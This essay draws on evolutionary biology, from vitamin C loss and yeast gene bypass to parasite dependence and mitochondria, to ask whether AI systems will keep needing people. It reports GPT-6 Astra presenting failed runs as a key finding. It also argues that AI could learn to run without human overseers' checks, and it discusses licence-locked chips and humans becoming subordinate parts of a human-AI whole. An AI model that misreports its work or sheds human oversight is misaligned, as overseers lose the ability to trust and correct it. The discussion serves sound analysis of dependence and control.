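All vertebrates need vitamin C, and most make their own. The ancestors of monkeys and apes stopped making it about 61 million years ago (Drouin, Godin and Pagé, 2011, *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates*). Lemurs and lorises still make it, according to the review *Vitamin C*. Guinea pigs lost the ability separately, about 14 million years ago, and so did some bats, some songbirds and the ancestor of most living fishes.

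In every case that researchers have traced, the same gene, *GLO*, failed. It codes for the enzyme that carries out the last step in making vitamin C. Drouin and colleagues explain that losing *GLO* stops only the production of vitamin C, whereas the enzymes for earlier steps also help to make other molecules. Riedl's idea of burden would predict this, since nothing else relied on the step that broke.

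The body still needed the vitamin, but food had replaced the enzyme as its source. Each day, gorillas eat 20 to 30 milligrams of vitamin C per kilogram of body weight and spider monkeys eat 106, while the recommended amount for American adults is about one. No species known to lack the enzyme lives on a diet poor in vitamin C.

Drouin and colleagues argue that losing the ability to make vitamin C was neutral. At least two lineages of birds appear to have regained the ability, and two bat species have working copies of the gene although close relatives with similar diets do not. Making the vitamin produces hydrogen peroxide, which can damage cells, but if that made the ability harmful overall, selection should have kept these birds and bats from having it.

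*Loss of vitamin C biosynthesis* (2025) challenges the neutral account. Schistosomes, the parasitic worms that cause schistosomiasis, need vitamin C from their host to produce eggs, and mice deficient in the vitamin avoided much of the disease. Mice that couldn't make vitamin C and were only intermittently deficient avoided both scurvy and death from the infection. The argument from birds and bats doesn't rule out such a benefit, which would depend on the local parasites. But a benefit to infected laboratory mice is weak evidence about primates 61 million years ago.

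Whatever the cause, monkeys and apes can't easily reverse the loss. Their *GLO* gene has lost seven of its twelve coding segments, and people who eat no vitamin C develop scurvy. Selection doesn't maintain a backup for an emergency that hasn't happened in millions of years. So the suggestion that an AI would keep people as caretakers in case of a solar flare depends on the AI's foresight, and isn't supported by how evolution treats backups.

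### When only copying speed counts

A classic experiment shows how quickly evolution can discard a part that is a burden when nothing else keeps it in place. Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria, and its genes consist of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. To spread in nature, the RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube with the finished enzyme and building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube. They repeated this about 75 times, cutting the copying time in stages to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes, so the RNA that finished copying soonest was the most likely to be carried over.

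After the fourth transfer, none of the new RNA could make a working virus. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. It took up building blocks 2.6 times as fast as the original, and each copy needed only 17 per cent as many, so it produced new copies about 15 times as fast (2.6 divided by 0.17).

The instructions for the coat had been essential to the virus, but in the tube they only slowed copying. The surviving RNA still had the sequences the enzyme uses to recognise what to copy. Random fragments of the original can't complete the copying process, even if they are just as short. The RNA still depended on the enzyme as much as before, though it no longer had to help make it.

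Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* uses this experiment as a warning about people. Sotala argues that humour, friendship and having separate minds may have lasted because our circumstances favoured them or left no alternative, and that competition could eliminate them once technology removes those constraints. Sotala writes that the RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220, a loss of 95 per cent, which is more than Mills and colleagues reported. The comparison also omits that the experimenters met every need of the RNA except copying and kept tightening the time limit, a narrower test than most organisms or companies ever face.

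### Taking essential genes out of yeast

Cavefish lost their eyes and the RNA lost its coat instructions after a change of surroundings made them unnecessary. *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes* (van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of whether an organism can also lose a part that it needs in its current surroundings. The study used baker's yeast, which has about 6,000 genes, roughly 18 per cent of them essential when the yeast grows on rich food in the laboratory.

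A cell that dies without a gene can't evolve a way around losing it, so the team had to keep the cells alive while mutations arose.

1. They deleted an essential gene from the yeast's chromosomes and gave the cell a fragile version of it on a plasmid, a separate ring of DNA. The fragile version works when the cell is cool and fails when it is warm.
2. They spread about 25 million of these cells on each of four to six plates, or 100 to 150 million in all, and kept them at temperatures where the fragile gene barely worked. Most cells grew slowly or not at all. A cell that happened to acquire a helpful mutation elsewhere in its DNA could grow into a visible colony.
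3. They moved the growing cells onto a chemical that poisons any cell still carrying the plasmid. The survivors had lost the plasmid and, with it, their last copy of the essential gene.
4. They confirmed that the gene was gone and read the survivors' DNA to find out what had changed.

The team tested 728 genes, about 70 per cent of all essential genes. For 124 of those tested, or 17 per cent, at least one strain survived without the gene. The number of new cases levelled off as the team tested more cells, so a larger experiment of the same kind would have found few more.

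Cells without the gene *NUP116*, which codes for part of the pores in the wall of the nucleus, survived by making more of a very similar protein from the gene *NUP100*. This is a replacement, since the second protein probably took over the same job. Cells without TOR complex 2, a group of proteins that switches on the production of certain fats, survived through mutations that switched a later part of that process back on. This is a bypass in the strict sense, though biologists also use the word for replacements. In about two-thirds of the cases the team could explain, the mutated gene worked in the same process as the missing one.

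There were few ways to survive the loss of most of these genes. The team isolated several independent survivors for each of 50 genes, each with a single helpful mutation. For 20 of the 50, the mutation was in the same gene every time. For another 13, the survivors had mutations in different genes, but those genes often worked together in one pathway or protein complex.

### What makes a gene hard to bypass

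An essential gene was harder to do without if it had no duplicate elsewhere in the genome or if it coded for part of a protein complex (a group of proteins that work together). Within some complexes, it was also harder to do without a gene whose protein held the complex together than one whose protein adjusted what the complex did. Cells could rarely do without genes for basic processes such as building and breaking down proteins, but they could often manage without genes for signalling or for transport in and out of the nucleus.

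Duplicates matter, as the *NUP100* case shows. In the larger of the two parts of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, cells could lose an essential component only if it had a duplicate.

The figures on complexes are weaker evidence than they look that belonging to a complex makes a gene harder to lose. The team examined 149 complexes in which they had tested at least two essential components. In 105, cells couldn't survive the loss of any tested component. In 11, they could survive the loss of each one, eight were mixed, and the team left the other 25 unclassified. But if complexes made no difference and each gene had a 17 per cent chance of being dispensable, a complex with two tested components would still have a 69 per cent chance of containing no dispensable one, close to the 70 per cent observed (105 of 149). Large complexes are more informative, because one with ten tested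 components would have only a 16 per cent chance. The 105 included large complexes such as the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins. Across all the genes tested, those that coded for parts of complexes were also dispensable less often than the rest.

Evidence on structure and regulation comes mainly from two complexes in which cells could lose some proteins but not others. In the nuclear pore, cells could lose proteins that line the channel and help select what passes through, but generally not those that form the frame. In RSC, a complex that repositions the packaging around DNA, the only proteins they could lose were two that regulate its activity. All eight mutations that made up for this loss fell within a stretch of 15 amino acids in RSC's motor, and they may have made the motor more active without its regulators.

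Human overseers, who check and correct an AI system, have a regulatory role, more like the proteins that adjust RSC than those that hold it together. A system could plausibly learn to run without their checks sooner than without electricity or chips. Two protein complexes can't establish a general rule, but they are evidence against assuming that whatever controls a process is the hardest part to remove.

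Van Leeuwen and colleagues trained a computer model on such traits, and on which genes other species can do without, to see whether it could predict the outcome for new genes. They then tested 28 more essential genes. Cells managed to survive the loss of seven of the 13 genes that the model rated most dispensable, but none of the 15 that it rated least dispensable.

### A wider search finds more ways out

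Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic analysis reveals the prevalence and principles of bypassable gene essentiality*, asked the same question about fission yeast, a distant relative of baker's yeast. They tested 142 of the 159 essential genes on one arm of a chromosome. They induced genetic changes rather than waiting for spontaneous mutations, using a mutation-causing chemical, DNA that jumps into genes and disrupts them, and plasmids that made cells overproduce particular proteins. With these changes, cells could do without 38 of the 142 genes, or 27 per cent.

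For 12 genes, both the jumping DNA and the overproduced proteins kept cells alive, but mostly through different helper genes. An earlier search in baker's yeast, which covered about a millionth as many cells per gene as van Leeuwen's, had put the dispensable share at only 9 per cent. Combining both searches with individual cases from other laboratories brings the total for baker's yeast to 205 dispensable genes, about 20 per cent of those tested.

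Part of the gap between the two yeasts reflects their biology. Fission yeast can't normally live without its mitochondrial DNA, but baker's yeast can, and many of the genes that fission yeast came to survive without are involved in using oxygen to release energy in the mitochondria. The share of parts that look indispensable also depends on how many kinds of change the search can try. More cells would have added little to van Leeuwen's total, but new kinds of change might have added a good deal.

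Li and colleagues also found that some essential genes are less important than others. Cells that lose one of the less important genes still die, but they often divide a few times first. These genes were easier to bypass, presumably because a small helpful change can make up for a small shortfall. Components of the same complex also tended to be alike in whether cells could evolve to live without them. In three follow-up tests on complexes with one dispensable component, the others were dispensable too.

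Both studies could make essential genes look harder to lose than they are. They used only standard laboratory conditions, and whether a gene is essential also depends on the rest of the genome. Van Leeuwen and colleagues repeated some of their deletions in three wild strains whose DNA differed from the laboratory strain's by less than 1 per cent. In the closest strain, one of ten supposedly essential genes was already nonessential, and the share was higher in the more distant strains.

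A search that relies on random mutation is more likely to miss solutions that require two mutations at once. Suppose that each of two helpful mutations turns up in one cell in ten million. Among 150 million cells, about 15 will have each mutation, but the chance that even one cell has both is roughly one in 700,000. Van Leeuwen's team found two genes, *YIP1* and *YRA1*, for which every survivor carried two helpful mutations, so both may have been necessary. Such cases should be rare when mutations arise by chance, though an engineer redesigning a genome could make both changes together.

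The experiments may also make essential genes look easier to lose than they would be in nature. Most of van Leeuwen's survivors grew worse than normal yeast. They lived because the experimenters had removed every competitor that still had the gene, and in the wild such competitors would usually have displaced them. Further mutations can bring the survivors' growth closer to normal. Cells without the gene *CDC25* survived once a mutation had disabled *IRA1*, and they grew better when a second mutation damaged the related gene *IRA2*, although the *IRA2* mutation alone couldn't keep them alive. Loss can also happen gradually, if a mutation that compensates for it spreads, perhaps by chance, while the essential gene is still present. The gene can then be lost with little harm.

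Comparisons between species suggest that something like this does happen. Fission yeast and baker's yeast separated about 500 million years ago, and 124 of the genes that Li's team tested in fission yeast have a single clear counterpart in baker's yeast. In the laboratory, a single genetic change let fission yeast live without 31 of the 124. Baker's yeast doesn't need the counterparts of 24 of those 31 genes (77 per cent), compared with 13 of the other 93 (14 per cent). Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that the dispensable genes of baker's yeast are also more often missing from distantly related species such as worms. Some of those genes are too young for worms to have inherited, but in other cases a species has lost a gene that its ancestors had and that baker's yeast still needs.

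## Can one party make another depend on it, and does the dependence last?

The yeast cells needed their essential genes because those genes did useful work. Some parasites have become essential without benefiting their hosts. The host has changed, or the parasite has changed it, so that removing the parasite harms the host. If AI systems can come to depend on people in this way, people might remain part of AI-driven processes even after machines do the work better.

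### Plasmids that kill the cells that lose them

Many bacteria carry plasmids. Copying a plasmid uses energy and materials, so a cell that loses its plasmid often grows faster, and the plasmid is easily lost when the cell has few copies. If a cell with four copies divides and each copy goes to either daughter at random, there is a one in eight chance that one daughter gets none.

Some plasmids carry a pair of genes, called a toxin-antitoxin system, that kills daughter cells that don't inherit the plasmid. Teru Ogura and Sota Hiraga described one in 1983 on the F plasmid of the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

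1. One gene codes for a toxin that jams an enzyme the cell needs for copying its DNA. The other codes for an antitoxin that binds to the toxin and makes it harmless.
2. The toxin lasts a long time, but one of the cell's own enzymes keeps breaking down the antitoxin. The cell stays healthy only while the plasmid supplies more.
3. A daughter cell without the plasmid inherits some of both proteins but can't make either. The antitoxin runs out first, and the toxin then kills the cell or stops it from dividing.

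The cell needs the plasmid only as protection from the plasmid's own poison. The benefit to the plasmid is less obvious, because killing a cell that has lost the plasmid doesn't put the plasmid back. Cooper and Heinemann (2000), in *Postsegregational killing does not increase plasmid stability*, found that the system helped a plasmid mainly when it was competing with another plasmid for the same cells, because cells that swapped it for the rival died along with the rival.

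Bacteria can escape this dependence. Saavedra De Bast and colleagues reported in 2008 that the plant pathogen *Erwinia chrysanthemi* has a similar pair of genes on its chromosome, and that the antitoxin from this pair protects cells that lose the F plasmid. The chromosome has replaced the plasmid by taking over the one service the plasmid provided.

Toxin-antitoxin systems may also make one whole organism depend on another. Midha, Rigden and colleagues (2021), in *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont*, describe a single-celled organism that depends on a bacterium living inside it. The bacterium has several sets of genes that resemble toxin-antitoxin systems, but the resemblance doesn't prove that these genes cause the dependence.

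### A wasp that needs its infection

*Wolbachia* are bacteria that live inside the cells of many insects and pass from mother to offspring. Most of their insect hosts can do without them, but the wasp *Asobara tabida*, which lays its eggs in fruit-fly larvae, can't. Dedeine and colleagues (2001), in *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, found the bacteria in every wasp they tested from 13 populations. When they removed the bacteria with an antibiotic, females produced no mature eggs. The same treatment didn't affect egg production in a closely related species that doesn't carry *Wolbachia*, which is good evidence that the drug itself wasn't the cause.

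The wasps carry three strains of the bacterium. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues (2004), in *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis*, found that females need one of them, wAtab3, to produce eggs. They used low doses of antibiotic to breed lines of wasps with different combinations of strains. Females from every line with wAtab3 had about 250 eggs each, whatever other strains they carried, and none of the 78 fully cured females had any. Cured females were otherwise normal in size and weight and behaved normally, and cured males were fertile.

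The bacterium doesn't seem to supply anything that eggs need. Pannebakker, Loppin and colleagues (2007), in *Parasitic inhibition of cell death facilitates symbiosis*, traced the problem to programmed cell death, the process by which a cell destroys itself. Insects use it to control egg development and to fight infections. In cured wasps, too many cells in the ovaries die. *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes a likely history in which the wasp responded to infection with more cell death and the bacterium suppressed it. Because eggs can't develop without some cell death, selection then favoured wasps with a stronger signal for it, which nothing suppresses once the wasp is cured.

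If this is right, the wasp now needs a bacterium to produce viable eggs, which its ancestors could do alone. Nobody observed the change, but Kremer, Charif and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, infer that it is recent because *A. tabida* is the only member of its genus with this dependence. The dependence also varies between populations. Females cured of the bacterium make no eggs if they come from a French population, while those from a Canadian one make a few that die early. The wasp's own genes account for this difference, so the dependence could weaken if selection ever favours wasps that need the bacterium less.

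### Amoebae that came to need a disease

The biologist Kwang Jeon watched amoebae become dependent on bacteria that had infected them. In the 1960s the bacteria spread through his laboratory amoebae and killed many of them. He kept the survivors going, and after about five years they were growing normally with the bacteria still inside. He then moved nuclei between infected and uninfected amoebae. A nucleus from a long-infected amoeba generally failed in a cell that had no bacteria, but the cell could recover if Jeon injected some.

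Jeon's laboratory later found that the bacteria switch off one of the amoeba's genes for a widely used enzyme, and that the amoeba then relies on a second gene that provides about half the enzyme activity. It is still uncertain how much this contributes to the dependence.

Beneficial partners often descend from parasites. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) cites a reconstruction from family trees in which 32 of 42 beneficial bacterial partners descended from parasites, nine began as helpers, and one was unclear. That reconstruction counts only partnerships that succeeded. The review *An Evolutionary Weakness* reports that many associations between bacteria and single-celled hosts reduce the host's fitness, and that lasting mutual need is fairly rare. Most of Jeon's infected amoebae also died. A party that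 tries to become indispensable after starting as a burden should therefore expect to be removed in most cases.

### What became of indispensable partners

Mitochondria are a strong example of lasting dependence. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* notes that every known organism with a cell nucleus had ancestors with mitochondria. But genes in the nucleus encode all but 13 of the more than a thousand different proteins that a human mitochondrion uses.

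Many of those genes moved to the nucleus one at a time. When a mitochondrion breaks open, bits of its DNA can end up in the nucleus. Very occasionally a copied gene works there, and the cell sends the resulting protein back to the mitochondria. The original gene is then a spare, and mutations can destroy it without doing harm. Genes rarely move the other way, because a cell can lose some of its many mitochondria but not its only nucleus. Other mitochondrial genes disappeared because the host already had an adequate substitute. The cell never stopped needing mitochondria, yet it came to control when they divide and to destroy the faulty ones.

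Some hosts control their partners more harshly. The algae inside corals give their hosts about 95 per cent of what they make by photosynthesis, and the coral keeps them short of nitrogen. Sørensen and colleagues report that the algae double in number every three days when living free, but only every 70 to 100 days inside a coral. The single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* also houses algae, and some strains can't live without them. The algae grow faster outside their host at every light level researchers tested. If darkness stops them producing sugar, their host eventually digests or expels them.

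Even mitochondria can be lost. Karnkowska and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, searched the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. They found no mitochondrial genes and none of the machinery that cells use to bring proteins into mitochondria. The gut has little oxygen, and *Monocercomonoides* gets its energy by breaking down food in the main body of the cell, so it doesn't need mitochondria for energy. Other organisms from low-oxygen environments usually keep a shrunken mitochondrion, probably because it still helps to build iron-sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to work.

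The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had acquired a different set of genes for building these clusters from bacteria. A relative, *Paratrimastix*, has both the bacterial genes and a reduced mitochondrion, which suggests that the change of surroundings first removed one reason to keep the organelle, the bacterial genes then removed the other, and only after that did the organelle disappear. Anyone who checked before then would have found that the cell still had its mitochondria, as all its ancestors had for more than a billion years.

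Cicadas show how an old partner can become easier to replace. They live on plant sap, which is poor in essential amino acids, and most depend on two kinds of bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, to make them. *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura et al., 2018) examined 24 Japanese species. All had *Sulcia*, but only nine still had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead. Family trees placed these fungi among parasites that kill cicadas, and showed that fungi had replaced *Hodgkinia* several times. In some lineages, one fungus had later replaced another.

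*Hodgkinia*'s genome had been decaying long before that. Bacteria sealed inside insects live in small, isolated populations, where selection is weak, as Kimura's formula predicts. They also lose genes that the host's protection makes unnecessary. The surviving *Hodgkinia* had small, unstable genomes, while the one fungus whose genome the team sequenced could probably make almost every amino acid, along with vitamins. The cicadas still needed amino acids, but the fungus was better able to provide them.

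### Bacteria built to need people

Biologists have also created dependence to keep engineered bacteria from surviving outside the laboratory. One old method is to delete a gene the bacteria need to make a nutrient, but they may find that nutrient in soil or get it from their neighbours. In 2015, two teams made *E. coli* that needed an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature.

Both studies used a strain in which engineers had already freed one of the 64 codons, which normally marks the end of a protein, to encode a synthetic amino acid instead. The engineers had changed all 321 genes that ended with this codon to use another stop signal, and had removed the protein that recognises the old one. Mandell and colleagues (*Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, 2015) used a computer to redesign essential enzymes so that they would hold their shape only with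 the bulky synthetic amino acid at their core. Rovner and colleagues (*Recoded organisms engineered to depend on synthetic amino acids*, 2015) inserted the codon into 22 essential genes, in various combinations, and isolated 60 dependent strains.

Each team measured the escape frequency, the share of cells that form colonies without the synthetic amino acid. The best strain from Rovner's team needed the amino acid in three essential proteins. None of about 10^11 cells escaped in seven days on plates, and none escaped in 20 days in liquid. Mandell's team also found no escapees from some of its strains, in tests that could have detected about two in 10^12 cells. By comparison, van Leeuwen's team never needed more than 150 million cells per gene to find its surviving yeast.

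Several dependencies are harder to escape than one, for the same reason that yeast rarely escaped through routes that required two mutations at once. If one cell in a million could overcome any given dependency, 100,000 of 10^11 cells would escape a single one, but the expected number escaping two independent ones would be only 0.1.

The dependencies may not fail independently. A mutation that made the cell put an ordinary amino acid wherever the special codon appeared could overcome several at once. If one cell in a billion had such a mutation, about 100 of the 10^11 cells would escape, whether the strain had three dependencies or thirty. Rovner's team deleted some of the cell's own genes that could mutate in this way. Mandell's design instead uses an enzyme with a redesigned core, which should not work with an ordinary amino acid in it.

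The dependencies must also hold while the supply continues. A cell that has overcome one of three dependencies still dies without the synthetic amino acid but lives well with it, so escape mutations could accumulate one at a time over many generations. Kunjapur and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution and in coculture with mammalian cells*, tested this by growing three populations of a dependent strain for 100 days while slowly cutting the supply, which favours any cell that needs less. None escaped, but by the end they grew at a normal rate on a tenth of the concentration their ancestor had needed.

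That last result may matter more for people than the failure to escape. If a customer still can't do without its suppliers but now buys a tenth as much from them, they have lost most of their trade. In Mohseni's model, people whom an AI needs only slightly are in the same position.

The bacteria also had disadvantages that a company or an AI system wouldn't share. The researchers controlled everything in the flask, including the food, and kept out competitors that could live without the synthetic amino acid. The bacteria could change only through random mutation. A hundred days is a long time for *E. coli* in a flask but short compared with the history of *Hodgkinia*.

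### Humans and AI as one individual

In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could merge into a single evolutionary individual, rather than how to keep two parties dependent on each other. An evolutionary individual is a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. A cell is one, although its nucleus and its mitochondria descend from separate microbes. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible human version in which people would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub.

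This takes more than close cooperation. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, requires that combinations of human and AI themselves reproduce, differ in ways that affect how many descendants they leave, and have descendants that resemble them. Developers retrain and update today's language models, and the models may change which people do well, but a person and a chatbot don't meet these conditions because they don't have offspring as a pair.

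AI systems that copied themselves and evolved could become partners of humans, much as free-living bacteria became partners of their hosts. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI evolving by natural selection is further off than those warning about it claim. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that a threat this serious justifies precautions before the science is settled.

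In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey imagines a simpler case, which he thinks is the clearest candidate. A law gives every child an AI device and has the contents of a parent's device copied onto it. Families would then pass on genes and AI together, and selection could act on the pair. The AI would depend on its human from the start. Rainey expects that humans would quickly come to depend on the AI too, and that the law would then no longer be needed.

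He supports this with an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters grew mixtures in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and used two small samples from each to start new ones. When they picked at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived. The strains didn't need each other, and the mixture lasted because the experimenters kept selecting for it. In models, such partners eventually evolve ways to keep the balance without outside selection, but the experiment didn't show this.

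Selection on families would also be slow. Suppose one type of human-AI pair leaves 10 per cent more descendants than another, a very large advantage, and passes on its traits perfectly. It would still take about 96 generations, or 2,400 years, to grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. People could come to rely on their devices much sooner through habit and lost skills, but that would be ordinary dependence and wouldn't require a new evolutionary individual.

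Companies might get there faster. Rainey notes in his 2026 article that firms compete but don't normally reproduce. If an AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, the firm's owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. Competition could then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep the workers who complied best with the AI's routines.

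None of this offers much to people who want to stay in charge. Rainey writes that humans could end up, like mitochondria, in an "essential but subordinate role", and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening, since in many earlier transitions the parts lost autonomy but the result was more complex and stable organisation. His argument is reassuring about the system as a whole, but not about the humans who would be parts of it.

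The loss of autonomy isn't certain either. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* warns against assuming too readily that people must lose freedom as their society becomes more complex. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that Rainey is setting out conditions for a merger, not predicting one.

### Chips that need a licence

The nearest AI counterpart to the synthetic amino acid is a chip that stops working without regular permission. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, discusses a version called offline licensing. An authority issues each chip a digital licence for a limited amount of use, and the chip checks that the licence is genuine. Once the chip has used up its allowance, it needs a new licence. If every chip capable of running advanced AI worked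 this way, no advanced AI system could run for long unless the authority kept issuing licences.

The idea of requiring licences for chips to run comes from export control, where the aim is to make smuggled chips useless. Keeping people necessary to AI is a more demanding use. The chips would depend on whoever issued the licences, which might be one government office or one company. Everybody else would be protected only as far as that issuer was accountable to them. The licence also wouldn't supply any of the AI's data, electricity or repairs. As with the F plasmid, the AI would need the issuer only because a mechanism made the issuer's absence harmful.

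The F plasmid's toxin genes are copied along with the rest of the plasmid, but a licence requirement carries over to the next generation of chips only if quite a few people keep wanting it. Chip designers would have to include it in every new model, though it adds expense and some customers would rather not have it. Governments would have to keep requiring it through changes of leadership, as would other countries that make advanced chips, including rivals who may suspect that the licences give a foreign power control over their economies. The companies that run AI would have to accept a supplier that can shut them down. Above all, the authority would have to remain willing to refuse licences, even when that meant stopping hospitals, banks and power grids that had come to rely on the same chips.

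## What do AI systems still need people for, and how fast is that changing?

AI systems already depend on people, even without a licensing scheme that requires it. People produce the data the systems learn from, judge whether the results are good, build and repair the hardware, and own and answer for the companies that use it. These dependencies are weakening at very different speeds.

### Training data

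Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting text, and people wrote nearly all the text that the early models learned from. Developers now also train models on synthetic data, which is generated by models. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a tool for making such data from the chip company NVIDIA. It cites collections of invented people whose traits match those of real populations, and a guide to generating trillions of tokens (word fragments).

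Synthetic data once seemed to have a strict limit. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Later models lost rare events and produced a narrower range of text, an effect called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a model given a passage about medieval church towers was listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

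Much of this loss happens by chance. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model generates 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, a successor trained only on those sentences never learns of the disease, and neither does any later model trained the same way. A harmless gene variant can vanish from a small population in the same way.

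Numerical data loses its spread too. If each generation fits a bell curve to *n* samples from the one before in the standard way, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each time. With 100 samples per generation, on average about 13 per cent of the original variance is left after 200 generations. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a similar result and recommends keeping some real data instead, since even 1 per cent changes the outcome.

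The usual reply to Shumailov's result is that developers don't have to throw the real data away. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, but developers can limit it by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

Limiting collapse doesn't ensure that models improve. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data can't make successive models better. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, in a simple statistical model, mixing real and synthetic data leads to collapse, while using them in two separate stages avoids it and sometimes beats training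 on the real data alone.

None of these results gives living people much protection. A developer can reuse the same archive of human writing indefinitely, so people have already done most of the work that holds off model collapse. New human data matter mainly where the world has changed or where no archive exists.

In mathematics and programming, developers can also train models without human examples. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. If the model succeeds once in 20 tries on average, 100 tries have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. Keeping only the correct answers therefore gives the next model better examples than the old one usually produced. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that training on synthetic data again improves with scale when such a check is available.

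The method needs something to check against. A computer can verify a proof or run a program's tests, but it can't easily tell whether a report answers its reader's question. The model can be asked to judge its own work, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that models refining their own text stop improving after a few rounds, and that flawed reflection can reinforce their mistakes. Using a different AI as the judge also has problems. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, as very good at producing what an AI grader rates highly and poor at working out what the user wanted.

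People are the original source of information about what people want, so AI systems may need them for this longer than they need their prose. But a developer can get that information from a modest sample of paid people, much as the AI in *Amplified Alignment* could manage with very few humans.

### Research and judgement

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tested GPT-6 Astra on practical work when OpenAI launched it in September 2026, and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. It also reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI considered the model the automated research intern he had wanted. Interns work under supervision, and the best evidence on whether AI could work without it comes from an organisation that tried to automate itself.

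Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the output as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

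One failure shows why a person still had to check the results. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people,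 which makes them poor judges of when people are no longer needed.

The result is less reassuring for Epoch's staff than it sounds. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed from a test once AI can do them, the test will tend to show AI failing at the rest. The top average score also rose from 65 to 82 per cent in about three weeks, which is a steep rise if Epoch graded both rounds the same way.

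These failures are compatible with AI writing most of the code, because coding is only part of an engineer's job. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, says coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Engineers first decide what to build, and after coding they test the software, fit it into a customer's systems and take responsibility for the results. Narayanan argues that AI has compressed only the coding and debugging.

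In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose training AI to do research with people, from ideas to experiments, instead of improving itself alone. They consider this safer and easier to achieve. It would make human researchers load-bearing for as long as mixed teams did better than AI alone. After that, laboratories would have to accept slower progress to keep them.

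### Physical work

Every AI system runs on chips that people make, house, power and repair. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, employs more than 40,000 people, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, employs more than 80,000. Data centres also need people to build them, and *Data Center Risks Include Schedules, Supply Chain, Labor*, by Adra, Geyer and Dahl, lists labour shortages among the risks that developers have to manage.

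Robots are the obvious replacement for people, but for years they seemed to need a lot of human teaching. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes the usual method, in which somebody remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times and a model learns from the recordings. The method works better than many expected. The test's designer had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do both from video.

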